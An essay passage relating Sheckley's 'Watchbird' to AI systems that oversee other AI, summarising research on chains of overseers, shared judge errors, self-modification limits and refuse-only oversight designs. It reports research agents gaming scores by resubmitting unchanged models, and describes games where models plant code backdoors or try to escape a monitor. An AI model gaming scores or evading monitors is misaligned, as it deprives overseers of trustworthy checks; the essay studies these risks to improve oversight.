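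Sheckley did not foresee the harm that large numbers can cause. The machines in "Watchbird" are dangerous even though there are few of them. Welchia caused trouble because it was on so many computers at once, although on each one it did what its author apparently wanted. The restricting circuit that the Hawks lacked would not have helped, because an unpatched Navy computer was a proper target. The Navy needed the worm to search more slowly or make fewer copies of itself.

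## Do AI systems that check other AI systems share the Hawks' faults?

Developers use AI systems to check other AI systems because people are too slow and too few, which is much the same reason the government in "Watchbird" turned to machines. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe human labelling of training data as slow and expensive, which makes it attractive to have a model do it. Models can be much cheaper. In Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an AI system called Jev marked about 5,000 items against written criteria in 29 seconds for about six cents. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* also raises the worry that models may come to write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow.

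An overseer is an AI system that checks, grades or blocks the work of another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built one that blocks work. They had AI agents invent ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. Before an agent could run an idea, the overseer read the code and checked it against three rules, one of which forbade using data from the tests that would later be used to score the method. The scoring program rejected any method without the overseer's approval.

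An overseer of this kind differs from a Hawk mainly in what its mistakes can do. If it misreads a rule, it rejects a good method or approves a bad one, but it cannot destroy the agent or attack other programs. A Hawk chooses its own targets and carries a weapon, so a similar misreading kills something. Welchia, which deleted a rival worm and altered the computers it entered, was much more like a Hawk than most overseers are.

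Target expansion can still occur in a milder form, when an overseer starts rejecting work that its makers meant it to pass. An overseer can do more lasting harm if developers use its grades as rewards in training, as they now do with some AI judges, because the other model then learns any mistake the overseer makes consistently.

### The chain of overseers

Gelsen expected each new machine to be stronger than the one it hunted. AI developers usually face the reverse. Their newest system is the most capable and the least proven, so whatever checks it will probably be weaker. One proposed answer is a chain of overseers, in which a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a stronger one still. Researchers call this nested or recursive oversight, and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan calls it bootstrapping.

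Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would hold. They treat each check as a game between an overseer and a model that is trying to get past it, and they give both players Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An overseer rated G beats a model rated H with this probability:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50 per cent chance. If it is 400 points behind, it has one chance in eleven.

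Engels and colleagues give each model a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They also give it separate ratings for how well it plays each side of a particular game. They assume that these game ratings rise in a straight line with general ability, except at the extremes. A model below some level cannot play at all, and above some level more ability stops helping, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

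Every check in the chain must work, because a bad system that gets past one check becomes the trusted overseer for the next. The chance that the whole chain works is therefore the product of the chances that each check works.

Suppose that the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that game ratings rise point for point with general ability on both sides. Let d be the domain gap, the number of points by which the final model outrates the first overseer at the game itself. If the chain has n equal steps, the chance that it holds is:

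[1 ÷ (1 + 10^((d − 400 + 400/n) ÷ 400))]^n

| Domain gap | Overseer's lead over a model of equal general ability | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| 300 | 100 points | 15.1% | 13.0% | 9.2% |
| 600 | 200 points behind | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

With a domain gap of 0, splitting the climb in two raises the chance of success at each step to 76 per cent, and both steps succeed 58 per cent of the time. A third step makes each check only slightly easier while adding another chance to fail, and with ten steps, all would succeed only 31 per cent of the time. With a domain gap of 600, splitting the climb in two raises the chance of success at each step from 3 to 9 per cent, but the chance that both succeed is below 1 per cent.

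Extra levels of oversight help only if the overseer would have the advantage over a model of the same general ability. Even then, a small advantage may not be enough, as the middle row of the table shows. In a game that favours the model being inspected, adding overseers beyond the first makes failure more likely.

Engels and colleagues then measured the ratings in four games, played by language models:

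- **Mafia:** five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate:** a judge hears two models argue opposite answers to a question and picks one.
- **Backdoor Code:** an overseer inspects programs for a hidden fault that another model has put there.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, while a third model narrates the events.

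The researchers estimate that, with a general gap of 400 points and the best number of steps for each game, oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All four fall far short of the standards the researchers cite from other industries, such as the American requirement that the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core be less than one in 10,000 a year.

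These numbers are rough, though. Most of the games took place between February and April 2025, with models that developers have since replaced. The strongest was only 274 points above the weakest on Chatbot Arena, so a gap of 400 points is larger than any the researchers observed. They tested only single checks and calculated the results for chains, and they acknowledge that in a real chain one failure might make the next more or less likely. They also instructed the models to behave deceptively instead of training them to, because many were proprietary and outsiders could not retrain them. The researchers assume that the stronger model is trying to defeat its overseer, and they do not estimate how often a real one would.

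The comparison between games is probably more useful than the percentages. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the opponent more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Developers have some choice in how a check works, so they can look for designs in which greater ability helps the overseer more.

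### Who checks the last overseer?

Every overseer seems to need an overseer of its own, a problem known as the regress. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives it a mathematical form in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, starting from Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No single method can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has that property.

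Gumbau Mezquita applies this to a system that rewrites itself. Under his assumptions, no algorithm can decide in advance, for every system, whether its safety status will stay the same after the next rewrite. He then imagines a supervisor above the system, another above that, and so on, each also able to rewrite itself. Adding another supervisor moves the problem up a level, so however many there are, nobody can be sure in advance that the top one will keep working correctly.

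The theorem rules out only a general guarantee given in advance. Gumbau Mezquita states that it does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that whether a particular system ever fails depends on that system. People can also, in principle, check one fixed system in one fixed, finite setting, though this might take impossibly long.

His argument depends heavily on the assumption that the supervisors rewrite themselves. He argues that a supervisor must be as general as the system it audits, because a weaker one would have blind spots. That justifies making the supervisor capable, but not letting it change itself. Developers could freeze a supervisor before deploying it and test any new version before using it. This would keep the supervisor from drifting, although it still could not guarantee the future behaviour of a system that goes on rewriting itself.

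Gumbau Mezquita also describes a way around the theorem: allow a system to make only a small, fixed set of changes to itself, which limits how much it can improve. A Hawk that could learn new flying tactics but not new targets would have fit this description. He also insists that the definition of safety must stay fixed while the system changes, because if it shifted to fit whatever the system did, everything would count as safe. The watchbirds' definition of murder did shift, but it became stricter until it prohibited almost everything.

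### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Developers can also have several overseers check the same piece of work. Unlike a chain, this works if any one of them catches the problem. If three overseers each miss one bad action in ten, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If they all have the same blind spot, the second and third add nothing. The watchbirds were an extreme case of this because they shared every definition.

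Goel and colleagues measured how alike language models are in their mistakes. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions. Their measure therefore removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

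A score of 0 means two models agree no more often than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a higher score means their mistakes overlap more.

They then asked nine models to judge answers from 39 models to thousands of hard questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For instance, one judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. The favouritism weakened but persisted after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

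More worryingly, a comparison of 130 models found that the more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes resembled those of similarly accurate models from other developers. If this continues, AI overseers will become more alike in their mistakes just as people come to rely on them to check work that people cannot check themselves. The evidence is a correlation on multiple-choice tests, so it does not show why the models make similar mistakes.

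Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether building an overseer differently would help. Jev returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, whereas an ordinary AI judge usually reasons before it decides. They gave three ordinary judges from different companies 84 cases in which Jev was most confident and disagreed with human raters. The judges gave the same answer as Jev 96.0 per cent of the time, when unrelated errors would have produced 50.3 per cent agreement. For a second system built like Jev, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. The middle verdict of a jury of judges was no more accurate than the best judge alone.

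Some of these "errors" are debatable. Among items that several people had rated, most of Jev's confident errors were on ones the raters disagreed about. The second system's errors on one set of student essays also did not follow the pattern. But the overlap persisted when the researchers used more expensive judges or asked for more reasoning, so paying for a better overseer may do little to remove shared errors.

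The overseer that Chen and colleagues used to approve code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents whose code it read. This is a weakness because the overseer might overlook the same things the agents do.

### Where AI checkers succeed

Their experiment still gives the best reason here for optimism. It covered ten faults, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked on each fault at once, proposing training methods and seeing one another's results. Public tests scored each method, and a separate check disqualified any that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

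The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, their top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so being able to make that many attempts is a real advantage.

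Another part of the study resembles one link in a chain of overseers. Chen and colleagues assigned Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after full training. The weaker model therefore made much of the correction, although the early version had already received some training in good behaviour and the audit did not look for other faults.

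The agents occasionally cheated. An AI monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents did not try very hard to avoid detection.

The work was safe to hand over because people had chosen the tests for success beforehand, and nothing an agent learned could change them. The Hawks' makers could have fixed their targets in a similar way, because they knew exactly what a watchbird was. But many questions in safety research are more like the question of what murder is, and nobody can write a test that settles them.

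Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for safety research. They asked experienced researchers to score proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then score again. They assembled 92 pairs of proposals from the clearest judgements. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, and they estimate that another human researcher would do so 77 per cent of the time. Nearly all the models scored close to chance, including some that lead on other kinds of work.

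With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, and the human figure shows that experts often disagree too. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. For now, an AI overseer is much more trustworthy when it applies a test people have written than when it judges which work is worth doing.

### An overseer that can only refuse

If an overseer's judgement is unreliable, its makers can limit what that judgement can change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a design in November, as part of a larger plan for AI agents that act under legal instruments, documents that set out in advance what each agent may do. A rule engine compares every proposed action with the written limits and refers certain cases to a responsible person.

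The learning part trains on that person's past decisions. It may refuse an action, narrow what an agent is allowed to do or require further approval. It may never give an agent more authority than the instruments allow, and it cannot overrule the rule engine. If the person keeps approving the same kind of action, it can propose a change to the rules, which only a person can accept. Blycha and colleagues point out that if the learning part makes a mistake, or even colludes with the agent, it can fail to stop an action but cannot authorise a forbidden one. The instruments can require it to run on a different model from the agent's, as a precaution against shared mistakes.

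This is a modern restricting circuit, and unlike Macintyre's it has a description of how it would work. *Governed Individuation* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent itself. What the agent learns may influence the actions it proposes but cannot raise a fixed ceiling on its authority. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of exceeding that ceiling depends on how reliably the system classifies each action and on the security of its cryptography, not on how wrong the agent's learned principles are.

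Refusing can also do harm. The watchbirds had no power to authorise anything either, and they nearly starved the country. Blycha and colleagues have the instruments limit how far the learning component may narrow an agent's authority, since a wrongful refusal could put a company in breach of contract. They have not yet measured how well the design works, but plan to do so in simulations.

Referring doubtful cases to a person also has a drawback. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) warns that reviewers tire, and that once they have more cases than they can handle, each extra referral uses up attention that a dangerous case will need. If there were too many referrals, Blycha and colleagues would narrow the agent's authority or require a second approver. They would also record the name of the person who gave each approval, but they accept that their design cannot ensure that the person thought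 about the decision.
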